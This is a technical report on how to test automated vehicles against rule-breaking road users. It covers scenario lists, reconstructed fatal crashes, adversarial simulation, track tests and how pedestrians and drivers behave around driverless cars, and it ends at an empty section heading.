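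A refusal must still be based on a real fault in the AV. If the AV crashed because the simulator modelled tyre grip incorrectly, the developer should fix the simulator and repeat the test. A high failure rate in deliberately difficult scenarios doesn't show how often the AV would crash per mile, but a single failure may be enough to justify refusal if the law requires the AV to avoid that particular crash.

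Passing could be enough where violation encounters are rare. Even if an AV crashed in every such encounter, its total crash rate could not exceed its rate of crashes in lawful traffic plus the encounter rate. On a fenced road inside a port, with trained drivers and barriers at every crossing, the encounter rate might be low enough to make this worst case acceptable. The operator would have to demonstrate that with records from the site. On a city street with one encounter per 500 miles, the same calculation gives a useless upper limit of about one crash per 500 miles.

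### Do skills learned in lawful traffic carry over?

The best argument for relying on lawful tests is that an AV needs no special skills to handle a violation. To avoid a red-light runner, it has to detect a car, estimate its speed, predict its path and brake, all of which it also does in lawful traffic. For example, an ambulance may legally cross on red, and the AV has to stop for it as it would for a careless driver.

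The argument is convincing for braking. An AV that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 14 m to stop from 54 km/h, whether or not the car in front is there legally. Tests in lawful traffic can measure stopping distance as well as any others, as long as they include emergency stops.

It is less convincing for perception. An AV waiting at a red light sees many cars crossing from the side, so it gets practice at detecting them. But a red-light runner may appear from behind a queue while the AV is moving at full speed. Lawful tests support the claim only if they include similar views, speeds and lighting.

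The argument is weakest for prediction, because an AV that wrongly assumes every car will stop at red still predicts correctly throughout a lawful test. It may even score better than a more careful AV, since it never slows down for a car approaching a red light a little fast.

Some of the autopilots that Li and colleagues tested passed a hard lawful test but failed an easier one. Since a pass doesn't always carry over even between lawful tests, a developer can't assume it will carry over to traffic that breaks the rules.

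A developer could test the argument directly with matched pairs of scenarios in which a car crosses the AV's path from the same place at the same speed. In one scenario, the car has priority at a junction without signals. In the other, it runs a red light. If the AV brakes equally early in both, its skill has carried over to rule-breaking traffic. If it brakes half a second later for the red-light runner, it is probably relying on the signal to predict what the car will do. At 54 km/h, that delay adds 7.5 m to the stopping distance, so an AV that could have stopped within 17 m needs almost 25 m.

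Developers can also switch off the part of the software that watches for cars failing to stop, then repeat the lawful tests. If the scores don't change, those tests can't detect that fault, so a good score doesn't show that the function works.

The strongest support would come from testing many software versions in both lawful traffic and violation encounters. If the lawful scores reliably predicted the violation scores, including for new versions and for types of violation the developer had not used to find the relationship, a developer could reasonably run fewer violation tests after each update. The prediction would have to be accurate enough to distinguish an AV that crashes in 1 of every 100 encounters from one that crashes in 1 of every 10,000. Establishing the relationship would itself require many violation tests.

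## Build tests that contain rule-breaking road users

Developers can most simply add a red-light runner to a test by scripting one by hand. They can also replay real crashes, simulate traffic based on recordings of human drivers, or use an algorithm to search for behaviour that makes the AV crash. They usually need more than one of these methods. For example, a hand-written test can show that an AV brakes for a red-light runner, but not how often the AV will crash per million miles.

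### Scenario lists from experts and crash reports

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the list of scenarios that Waymo used before it started driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. In every scenario, the AV is the responder, which means it has to react to another road user's surprising action. Some of those actions are legal, such as a sudden lane change, while others are clear violations, such as running a light at high speed in the middle of the red phase.

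The engineers first combined types of road user, manoeuvres, road layouts and traffic signals, and removed the combinations that could not lead to a conflict or lay outside the ODD. They then compared the remaining combinations with crash databases, videos of crashes and near-crashes, and recordings from Waymo's own cars. They also used local data to add scenarios. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in suburban Chandler, Arizona, so they included people who break out of a crowd into the AV's path. They also included a person who jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

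The final list had over 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. In each group, the ADS had to prevent both collisions and serious injuries at least as well as NIEON, Waymo's attentive reference driver, so good results with cyclists couldn't make up for bad ones with crossing cars. The ADS met this standard.

Waymo also checked the list against events from test drives. It reviewed 419 simulated collisions, which showed what could have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. The list did not cover 106 of them, or 25%, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. If a company with more than ten years of road testing missed a quarter of these events, a new developer will probably miss more. An assessor should ask how the share of missed events has changed over time, because a list that misses 4 of the next 400 events is much more complete than one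 that still misses 100.

A list like this can't produce a crash rate, because Waymo did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur. Frequent failures are also expected by design, because the engineers avoided filling the list with scenarios that were very easy or impossible for the reference driver. Such scenarios would not separate good drivers from bad ones.

Even a count of collisions needs interpretation. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new software version collided more often than the old one. The new version braked early and hard, while the old one braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it, since the ADS still met the standard. An assessor might agree, but would need to see the individual runs first.

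### Real crashes with the AV in each role

In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler between 2008 and 2017. They replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's ADS. In some runs it replaced the initiator, whose unexpected action led to the crash, and in others it replaced the responder. The responder counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

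| Role of the AV | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Outcome unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In one of the crashes, a speeding driver ran a red light. According to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), when the AV replaced that driver, it avoided the crash by keeping to the speed limit and stopping at the light. When it replaced the other driver, it approached on green, predicted that the speeding car would not stop, and slowed down until that car had passed.

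Only the 39 responder simulations show how the AV responds to other people's violations. The 52 initiator simulations show that the AV obeys the rules and yields correctly, which a developer could also test in lawful traffic. Combining the two sets would give a 92% success rate and hide the difference.

Even the 82% includes crashes that the AV avoided through ordinary driving, without any emergency manoeuvre. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) counted only the 16 cases in which a conflict had already begun. In this comparison with NIEON, mentioned earlier, the ADS prevented 12 of the crashes and the model prevented 10. With so few cases, the ADS's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 93%. The injury results favour the ADS more clearly. It removed 93% of the serious injury risk, compared with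 84% for the model, and had the lower risk in every simulated event.

Nobody can dismiss the violation in a reconstructed crash as unrealistic. However, police reports leave out details, and each crash provides only one combination of speeds and positions. If the red-light runner had arrived half a second later, the result might have been different. A developer should therefore vary the speeds and positions in each crash instead of replaying it once.

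*Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) points out another weakness of replays, which is that road users who follow recorded paths can't react to the AV. This matters little for a driver who never looked up, but a replayed pedestrian keeps walking even if a real one would have jumped back.

Finally, such a set contains only crashes that human drivers failed to avoid, so it misses situations that people handle easily but in which an AV may crash. Events from the AV's own driving can fill part of this gap. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a real collision between a Waymo vehicle crossing on green and a car that ran a red light. It also describes a lorry that failed to stop at a stop sign, where the simulated AV braked from 44 to 31 mph in response. Developers should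 turn every such event into a permanent test.

### Traffic models fitted to recorded driving

To estimate a crash rate, a developer needs simulated traffic in which people break rules about as often as they do on real roads. Yan and colleagues built such a model for multi-lane highways from about 8,200 hours of recorded driving. For each combination of speed, gap and relative speed, they counted how often drivers accelerated, braked or changed lanes. The simulated drivers then take these actions at random with the same frequencies.

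Small errors in those frequencies can add up. If simulated drivers brake slightly too rarely, the gaps between cars drift further from real ones with each step, and the estimated crash rate can end up far too low. Yan and colleagues therefore adjusted the model until its long-run speeds and gaps matched the recordings.

The model includes speeding and close following to the extent that the recorded drivers did them. But the researchers used only data from dry roads in daylight, at speeds of 72 to 144 km/h. They modelled free driving, car following and four kinds of lane change, but no junctions, so the model can't simulate a driver running a red light. An assessor who reads that an AV passed tests in "naturalistic" traffic should ask which violations the model can produce.

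Crashes in realistic traffic are also very rare, so most of the simulation time is wasted. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) found that testers could fix this by having the other cars drive normally almost all the time, with one occasionally making a dangerous manoeuvre. Importance sampling then corrects the results for these manoeuvres being more common in the test than on the road.

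The difficulty is choosing the moment and the manoeuvre. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to do this. In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions and adjusts itself according to a reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because almost every moment in traffic is harmless and teaches the network nothing about crashes. The dense version works as follows:

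1. The software simulates traffic and estimates, at each moment, how likely the AV is to crash within a short time, such as the next second.
2. It deletes the moments without a meaningful risk and joins up the rest.
3. It trains the network on what remains, so that the network learns when a nearby car should make a dangerous manoeuvre, and with what probability.
4. In the final tests, it weights each crash by how likely the same events are in normal traffic.

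In one experiment, the software deleted 99.3% of all time steps, including 80.5% of the simulated drives in full. The reward for a simulated drive `x` is:

`r(x) = −I(x) · [P(x) / q(x)] · [P(x) / q_b(x)]`

`I(x)` is 1 if the AV crashes in drive `x` and 0 if it doesn't. `P(x)` is the probability of that drive in normal traffic, `q(x)` is its probability under the network in training, and `q_b(x)` is its probability under the fixed rules that generate the training data. The penalty is largest for crashes that are fairly likely on the road but rarely produced by the network, so the network has to produce them more often to reduce it. The average penalty is also the part of the estimate's variance that training can change, so a better reward means the developer needs fewer tests.

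In a simulation of a two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues needed 190 million tests in normal traffic to reach a set level of precision, and about 91,000 with the trained network, roughly 2,100 times fewer. Across all their experiments, testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also drove a real car running Autoware on two test tracks and fed simulated traffic into its software, so that the car reacted to the simulated vehicles.

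These factors compare two ways of testing in the same traffic model, so they provide no evidence that the model contains the right violations. In the experiment with the deleted time steps, the network controlled the eight nearest cars, which could change lanes or choose an acceleration between −4 and +2 m/s². No car could brake at 8 m/s², however many tests the researchers ran. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, gives a driver running a red light as an example of the dangerous moments that the method keeps, but the method can keep such moments only if the traffic model produces them.

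Later work has built on the method. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies it to environments that adapt to the vehicle being tested. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) uses risk fields, which rate the danger around the AV, to give the learning algorithm frequent feedback that engineers can interpret. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses adversarial training to prepare the driving software itself for rare situations.

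Training against simulated adversaries is sensible, but it complicates testing. If the developer and the assessor use the same adversaries, the ADS may score well only because it has learned how they behave. The assessor should reserve some adversaries that the developer has never seen.

### Learned traffic agents and world models

Many newer simulators replace tables of frequencies with neural networks. A learned traffic agent is a simulated road user whose network has learned from recordings how to move in response to the vehicles around it. A generative world model produces the whole scene, sometimes including the camera images the AV would receive. Both can produce violations that nobody programmed.

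It is much harder to establish whether they produce the right violations. Suppose a developer films a junction for 66 hours, the length of the drone dataset in the previous section. At 3.2 violations per hour, the footage would contain about 210 red-light runners. If only 1 in 50 enters more than three seconds late, the network has four examples of the most dangerous kind. It might never reproduce them, or it might reproduce the same four drivers repeatedly.

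Labelling errors can also teach the network the wrong behaviour. With the original signal labels of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, an agent would train on more than five times as many scenarios with red-light runners as with the corrected labels.

The published evidence is limited. The stop-sign example from TrafficBotsV1.5 shows that a learned agent can produce what looks like a violation, but it doesn't show that this happens at a realistic rate. Average realism scores are also a poor guide, because if 3% of scenarios contain a red-light runner, a simulator could get all of those wrong and still be right in 97% of scenarios.

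A developer could instead model why drivers break the rules. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes predictive models, which reproduce what drivers do, from cognitive models, which simulate how they take in and process information. In a cognitive model, a driver might look at a phone for two seconds, miss the light turning red and enter the junction without braking. The developer can then use data on how long people look away from the road, which is easier to collect than recordings of red-light crashes. Drivers who see the light change and speed up on purpose need a separate model.

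For any of these models, an assessor should ask for a comparison with footage not used in training. The comparison should cover how many violations of each type occur per hour, and how late and how fast the violators are.

### Searching for failures

Adversarial search looks for situations in which the AV crashes, without trying to reproduce normal traffic. Even simple forms save time. *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2019) simulated pedestrians beside a road as an AV approached at 9 m/s. A test counted as useful if a pedestrian stepped out close to the AV but far enough away that a crash was avoidable. Pedestrians who waited for the AV to come near produced twice as many useful tests as those who moved at random. The simulated AV never braked, so the study measured the quality of the tests,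 not the safety of a vehicle.

The share of these tests that end in a crash can't be used as a crash rate for normal traffic. In the highway simulation by Feng and colleagues, the AV crashed in about 1 of every 310 tests with the trained network and in about 1 of every 6.3 million in normal traffic. Reporting the first figure as the crash rate would overstate it by a factor of about 20,000. Feng and colleagues could correct for this because their software recorded how likely each manoeuvre was in normal traffic. Without that record, a search can find examples of failures but can't be used to estimate how often they would happen.

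Examples are still valuable, since one avoidable crash can reveal a fault that needs fixing. But a search may also produce cars that swerve at the AV in ways no human driver would, or find the same fault 500 times. The developer should group the crashes by cause, remove the implausible ones and check which of the rest the AV could have avoided.

Kusano and colleagues also point out that if the search adapts to each software version, every version gets different tests, and the results are hard to compare. A developer can solve this by adding the tests the search finds to a fixed list.

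A search that finds nothing is weak evidence unless the search is known to work. The developer can check this, as with the lawful tests, by switching off the software that watches for red-light runners and seeing whether the search finds the fault.

### A red-light runner, worked through

An AV is approaching a green light at 15 m/s (54 km/h). A building hides the cross street. A car that is running the red light comes into view `s` metres from the AV's path, travelling at `u` metres per second. At that moment, the AV is `x` metres from the car's path. Each vehicle has to travel 8 m beyond the edge of the other's path to clear it. If neither driver reacts, they collide when:

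`15·s/u − 8 < x < 15·(s + 8)/u`

Below the lower limit, the AV crosses before the car arrives, and above the upper limit, the car has passed before the AV gets there.

If the AV brakes with the values from the EU's cut-in rule, which amount to a delay of 0.25 seconds followed by braking at 6 m/s², it needs 22.5 m to stop. It may not have to stop, because slowing down gives the other car time to get out of the way. The other car clears the AV's path after `T = (s + 8)/u` seconds. By then the AV has travelled `15·T − 3·(T − 0.25)²` metres, or 22.5 m if it has already stopped. If `x` is larger than that distance, there is no crash.

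Suppose the car appears 20 m from the AV's path at 54 km/h. If the AV doesn't brake, the two collide when the AV is between 12 and 28 m away. If it brakes, it avoids the crash when it is at least about 20 m away, which covers roughly half of that range. The table gives this share for other values.

| Speed of the red-light runner | Visible from 10 m | From 20 m | From 30 m | From 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
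| 36 km/h | 36% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 54 km/h | 17% | 49% | 98% | 100% |
| 72 km/h | 9% | 28% | 58% | 99% |

When the rule-breaking car is visible from 40 m, nearly all crashes are avoidable, and the tests can be too easy. At 54 km/h, an AV that reacts half a second late still passes all of them. When the car is visible from 30 m, the same AV avoids only 60% of the crashes, compared with 98% for the AV that reacts faster.

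The table also assumes that the AV starts to respond as soon as it sees the car, but in practice the AV can't be sure that the car won't stop. Suppose the stop line is 5 m from the AV's path. Until a car doing 54 km/h is about 24 m from that path, it can still stop at the line by braking at 6 m/s². An AV that waits until the car reaches that point avoids 65% of the crashes, whether the car came into view at 30 m or at 40 m. Better sensors would not help this AV, because the delay comes from how it predicts what other drivers will do.

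A developer can draw test cases from these ranges in four steps:

1. Measure the speeds of red-light runners and the sight distances at junctions in the ODD.
2. Draw a speed and a sight distance at random, calculate the range of AV positions that would lead to a collision, and draw a position from it.
3. Calculate whether the AV could avoid the crash.
4. Run the avoidable cases as pass/fail tests and the unavoidable ones as tests of how much the AV reduces the harm.

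The developer should also record how often each combination occurs on the road, so that the results can count towards a crash rate.

### Mcity's rule that test cases must be foreseeable and preventable

*Conducting the Mcity ABC Test* (Peng, 2020) describes a track test for AVs built on a library of 50 scenarios, including one in which a vehicle breaks the rules at a traffic light. Every test case must be foreseeable and preventable within the AV's operational design domain, because Peng considers unpreventable cases useless for judging how competently an AV behaves.

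Peng sorts cases by how quickly and how hard the AV would have to brake. The braking levels come from a study of 107 drivers over 110,000 miles. Of their decelerations, 99% were below 0.23 g, 99.9% below 0.41 g and 99.99% below 0.65 g. The last column applies these levels to an AV that has to stop from 54 km/h.

| Boundary between | Response time | Braking | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible and hard | 0.2 s | 0.65 g | 21 m |
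| Hard and moderate | 0.4 s | 0.41 g | 34 m |
| Moderate and easy | 0.6 s | 0.23 g | 59 m |

Every AV gets the same number of easy, moderate and hard cases. The testers draw the exact values at random and don't reveal them in advance, so a developer can't tune the AV to them. This is a fair way to compare vehicles, and it avoids blaming an AV for crashes that nothing could have prevented.

However, the rule leaves out how an AV behaves when it can't avoid a crash. For example, the red-light runner might appear 20 m away at 54 km/h when the AV is 18 m from the car's path. The AV can't stop in time, but braking at 6 m/s² would reduce its speed at impact from 54 km/h to about 26. That removes about three-quarters of its kinetic energy, which could decide whether somebody survives. An AV that didn't brake at all would lose no marks, because the test would not include this case.

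Whether a crash counts as preventable also depends on the AV's speed. On Peng's figures, an AV travelling at 54 km/h cannot avoid hitting anything that appears less than 21 m away, but at 36 km/h the limit is about 10 m. An AV that drives fast past a blind corner therefore has more of its crashes excused than one that slows down. To prevent this, a tester can base the limit on the speed at which a competent and careful driver would have approached.

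A judgment about what is foreseeable is only as good as the data behind it. Peng's figures for left turns came from 2,000 turns at a single junction, enough for ordinary driving but too few to reveal rare violations. If nobody in the data drives the wrong way, the tester still has to decide whether a wrong-way driver is foreseeable. US crash records show that wrong-way drivers are foreseeable on divided highways.

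### Showing that a simulated violation is realistic

Most of these tests run in simulation, so an assessor has to know how far to trust the simulation. The European Commission's 2022 regulation lists five properties to assess, and its 2026 amendment left them unchanged. The questions in the table apply them to a red-light test.

| Property | What it covers | Question about a simulated red-light runner |
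|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulation can do, and its risks | Can cars enter on red, and does the log record collisions inside the junction? |
| Accuracy | How well it reproduces real data | Do the violators match real ones in speed and delay? |
| Correctness | Whether the data and algorithms are sound | Does the result change if the time step is halved? |
| Usability | The training and experience that users need | Do the testers know which default settings prevent violations? |
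| Fitness for purpose | Whether it suits the ODD and the ADS | Does it include the ODD's junctions with poor visibility? |

The manufacturer has to document all this in a simulation handbook. It must keep every version of the software that produced evidence for certification, and trace each result back to the version and settings behind it. It must check the code for errors and identify which inputs affect the results most. It also has to compare the simulation with reality on measures chosen in advance, such as when the AV starts to brake. The assessment ends by defining the range of uses for which the simulation is credible. For example, a simulator might qualify for cut-ins on dry roads but not for red-light runners at night.

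The manufacturer must also estimate how uncertain the results are and add safety margins where necessary. For example, if the simulated stopping distance could be wrong by 1 m, a run in which the AV stops 50 cm short of the other car shouldn't count as a pass.

Violations cause the most trouble when a simulation is compared with reality. A developer can film thousands of lawful crossings in a week, but ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler yielded only 16 conflicts for Waymo's comparison with its reference driver. Staging violations on a track helps to a limited extent. Before each launch, Waymo repeats about 70 simulated scenarios on a track with the same software. It checks that the simulation produces at least as many collisions as the track tests, and that the simulated AV is usually level with or ahead of the real one, so it isn't slowing down sooner.

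This is a sensible check, because it makes the simulation err on the side of caution. But the tests use soft targets such as pedestrian and cyclist mannequins, which the AV can hit without hurting anyone. Success with a mannequin is little evidence that the simulation is right about a car crossing at 70 km/h. There are also only 70 tests, so even if all of them agreed with the simulation, it could still be wrong in about 4% of similar cases.

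A developer can get further by checking the parts of a violation separately:

- **Detection:** lawful cross traffic provides plenty of real data on how well the sensors detect a fast car from the side, as long as some of those cars are partly hidden.
- **Braking:** track tests can measure it on wet and dry surfaces.
- **The violator's path:** film of harmless red-light running shows realistic speeds and delays, though the most dangerous drivers may differ from the rest.
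- **The violator's reaction:** recordings rarely show what a red-light runner does on noticing another car, so the developer should test several possibilities, including no reaction at all, and report the worst result.

Parts that each work correctly can still interact in unexpected ways, so some tests must stage a complete violation on a track, with a soft dummy car in place of the red-light runner. Similarly, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) accepts neither simulation nor real driving alone as enough to decide that an AV is ready.

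### What an assessor should ask for

The EU's minimum list of physical tests includes stationary vehicles, crossing pedestrians and cyclists, cut-ins and hard braking by the car in front. It also requires drives through junctions with traffic lights, but no test in which another vehicle runs a red light. The approval authority can request additional scenarios within the ODD, and should do so here. For violation tests in general, an assessor should ask the developer for:

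- the source of each scenario, and the share of recent dangerous events on the road that the list did not cover;
- the ranges of speed, delay and sight distance, with the local measurements behind them;
- the number of cases excluded as unavoidable, the approach speed used to decide this, and the impact speeds in those cases;
- separate results for the AV as initiator and as responder;
- both raw and weighted results from any adversarial test, with the probabilities behind the weights;
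- track results for at least one complete violation of each main type, next to the simulator's predictions from before the test.

The order in the last request matters because a developer who sees the track result first can adjust the simulator until it matches. The match is then little evidence that the simulator will be accurate for the next violation.

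## Account for how people and automated vehicles affect each other

The red-light runners and careless pedestrians in a violation test are usually modeled on people recorded around human drivers. People may behave differently around an AV. A driver may cut in front of it because they know it will give way, and a pedestrian may step out because they trust it to brake. A violation rate from before AVs arrived could therefore be wrong for an AV's safety case, even if the developer measured it carefully at the right junctions.

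Few simulators model how people and automated vehicles (AVs) affect each other. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of the field, most methods either treat every road user as human-like or focus on the AV's own planning and ignore how drivers adapt to it. There are not yet large-scale recordings of how people's behaviour changes as the share of AVs rises, so developers have to rely on small experiments, crash reports and recordings made by AVs. These sources often conflict.

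### Drivers who follow an AV too closely

Suppose an AV is travelling at 54 km/h with a car 13.5 m behind it, a gap of 0.9 seconds. The AV mistakes a plastic bag for an obstacle and brakes at 8 m/s². The driver behind takes 1.2 seconds to react, brakes at 7 m/s² and hits the AV at about 34 km/h. If the AV had braked at 4 m/s², the gap would never have dropped below about 7 m.

A simulation with lawful traffic would not reveal this problem. SUMO's standard model, for example, keeps every car far enough back to stop safely, so an AV can brake for no reason any number of times without a collision.

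Real AVs are often hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light in 24 of those cases, moving in 13, and yielding to somebody in 6.

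If an AV rarely causes crashes, other people's mistakes will account for most of the crashes it is in, even if they make no more mistakes than before. A high share of crashes caused by other people therefore doesn't show that they hit AVs more often than they hit other cars. Comparing crash rates is more useful. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found 13 two-vehicle crashes in which a driverless Waymo was struck from behind over about 50 million miles. That rate was 40% lower than the rate for human drivers, but with so few crashes the true rate could be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher. Waymo's own study, as reported by ScienceBlog, found a slight increase in Phoenix.

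*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle only 0.12 times as often as they were struck, compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers. Abrupt braking could explain the low ratio, since it could cause AVs to be hit more often. Jang found no sign of this, because the AVs were stationary at impact in 52% of the rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. But a car that brakes suddenly may still be moving when the next one hits it, so this check can't rule out abrupt braking as a cause.

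A few individual crashes suggest that an AV's braking can contribute to other vehicles hitting it. In Phoenix, another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo that had braked and changed lanes for a dog. Another Waymo was hit after stopping for a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed. Developers should therefore run tests in which other vehicles follow the AV closely, and count how often the AV brakes harder than it needs to.

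It is less clear whether people follow AVs more closely than other cars. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) summarises several earlier studies. In a field test with 18 drivers, people accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter headways (the time between one vehicle and the next) around AVs. In recorded traffic, headways behind AVs were also shorter, and they varied less. In another field experiment, drivers responded differently to an AV only when they could see that it was automated. If that result holds, a developer could change how people drive around an AV by hiding its sensors.

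Small samples and different recording sites help explain why the results vary. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared the headways of cars leaving a queue at traffic lights in two datasets, which contained 10 and 73 cases of a human following an AV. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) adds that researchers often record AVs at different speeds in different places, so the road may partly explain apparent effects of automation.

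### Drivers who cut in

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings from Waymo's cars to compare 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo with 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven vehicles. It measures the gap when the car cutting in crosses into the lane.

| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
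| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Drivers typically left the Waymo about 2 m less room, but they made fewer of the tightest cut-ins. A short gap is also less dangerous if the car cutting in is faster, and here it was typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo. Alhuraish and colleagues interpret this as a higher closing speed, but by their own definition it means the other car was pulling away. In that case, the EU's cut-in formula would set no minimum gap.

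The danger comes when the other driver cuts in and then brakes, which the EU's formulas do not cover. In one recorded case, a driver cut in 7.6 m ahead of the Waymo and slowed down. The gap shrank to 5 m and the time to collision fell to 1.1 seconds before the Waymo's braking restored a safer margin. A developer who tests this manoeuvre only with the gaps people leave in front of human drivers will make the test too easy.

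Drivers may leave shorter gaps because they expect the AV to give way, or because they have learned that it brakes reliably. Alhuraish and colleagues also point out that the Waymo leaves more space ahead, which may affect the gaps. The number of cut-ins doesn't show whether drivers single out AVs, because the larger group covers every human-driven vehicle within 75 m of the Waymo.

Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, asked 36 drivers about simulated encounters in a web experiment. Those with an aggressive or moderate driving style were more likely to behave aggressively towards an AV than towards a human driver. They also felt more anxious, so contempt for the AV's caution may not fully explain their aggression. The drivers were answering a questionnaire, so they risked nothing by choosing an aggressive response.

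Chung and colleagues reached a more encouraging result from 7,636 lane changes, also recorded by Waymo's cars. They sorted drivers into "cooperative" and "defective" groups, using measures such as how long a lane change took and how sharply the car turned. AVs were more often cooperative than human drivers. When the researchers simulated repeated encounters, cooperation increased whatever the share of AVs. But they warn that the study mainly demonstrates a method, because the dataset contains errors.

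### The crosswalk game

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies the game to a pedestrian and a car at a crosswalk. The pedestrian would most like to cross while the car stops, but would rather wait than be hit. Because pedestrians can't be sure a human driver is sober and paying attention, most wait even when they have priority. An AV is never drunk and is programmed to yield, so pedestrians can cross whenever it has room to brake.

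*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) assigns numerical payoffs to a similar game between a cyclist and a vehicle. The table shows the cyclist's payoffs, except for the option of getting off and walking, which is never the best choice at these values.

| Cyclist | Vehicle | Payoff with a human driver | Payoff with an AV |
|---|---|---|---|
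| Rides across | Stops | 20 | 20 |
| Rides across | Keeps going | −500 | −500 |
| Waits | Keeps going | 8 | 5 |
| Waits | Stops | 6 | 3 |

If a human driver keeps going with probability `q`, the cyclist should ride across when:

`20·(1 − q) − 500·q > 6·(1 − q) + 8·q`

This is true only if `q` is below 14/522, or about 2.7%. In the mixed equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, human drivers keep going 2.7% of the time and cyclists ride across 6.3% of the time, so they collide in about 1 in 590 encounters. An AV always stops in this model, so the cyclist compares 20 with 3 and rides across every time.

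Michieli and Badia found that collisions became rarer as the share of AVs rose, but this follows from the assumption that an AV always stops. If an AV failed to stop in 1 of every 400 encounters, it would be about ten times as reliable as the human driver, but the cyclist would still do best by riding across every time. The two would then collide in 1 of every 400 encounters, which is more often than with human drivers. Cyclists cross about 16 times as often in front of the AV, so it would have to be about 16 times as reliable as the human driver to keep collisions from being more frequent.

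The payoffs are invented, so these rates do not describe any real street. But the calculation shows why a developer can't predict the AV's failures by multiplying its failure rate by the number of people who step out in front of human drivers.

Millard-Ball suggests fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking as responses. Michieli and Badia tested a fine worth 15 points and found that cyclists would wait and AVs would go. But they also raised the payoff for waiting from 3–5 points to 15–18. With the fine alone, riding across in front of a stopping AV would still be worth 5 points and waiting only 3, so the cyclist would keep riding. They also assumed that every offender would be fined, which doesn't happen in any city.

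### What pedestrians do in experiments

The evidence on pedestrians is mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian survey in which 493 people were more willing to make risky crossings in front of AVs than in front of human drivers, as the crosswalk game predicts. It also describes a French virtual-reality experiment in which 60 people hesitated in front of AVs and took longer to cross. People may say they trust an AV but still hold back when one approaches.

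In the French experiment, when an AV gave way in the near lane, people tended to accept shorter gaps in front of human-driven cars in the far lane. An AV that stops perfectly could therefore still encourage someone to walk into the path of another car. The AV would pass a test that records only its own collisions, so developers should also record collisions between other road users.

Recordings of close encounters suggest that pedestrians are more cautious around AVs than around human-driven vehicles. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) found that pedestrians gave way in 46% of encounters with AVs and 37% of those with human-driven vehicles. Giving way meant slowing or stepping back while the vehicle carried on with little braking. The AVs therefore did not always yield, contrary to the main assumption of the crosswalk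 game.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) used a real AV that sometimes did not yield. Each of 27 pedestrians crossed its path 20 times, and the pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts. A passenger could cut the power in an emergency and had to do so three times. The participants involved said they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that protection. So some people do exploit a guaranteed stop, but these pedestrians had much less to fear than people on a street because the AV moved at only 0.2 m/s, far slower than walking pace.

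The way AVs drive is also changing. A Waymo director told the Wall Street Journal that the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", according to Pixel Envy's *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers*. If cars yield less often, people may stop taking advantage of them, but someone who still expects them to yield as before could step out in front of one. A developer who changes when an AV yields should check again how people respond.

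### Whether drivers become calmer

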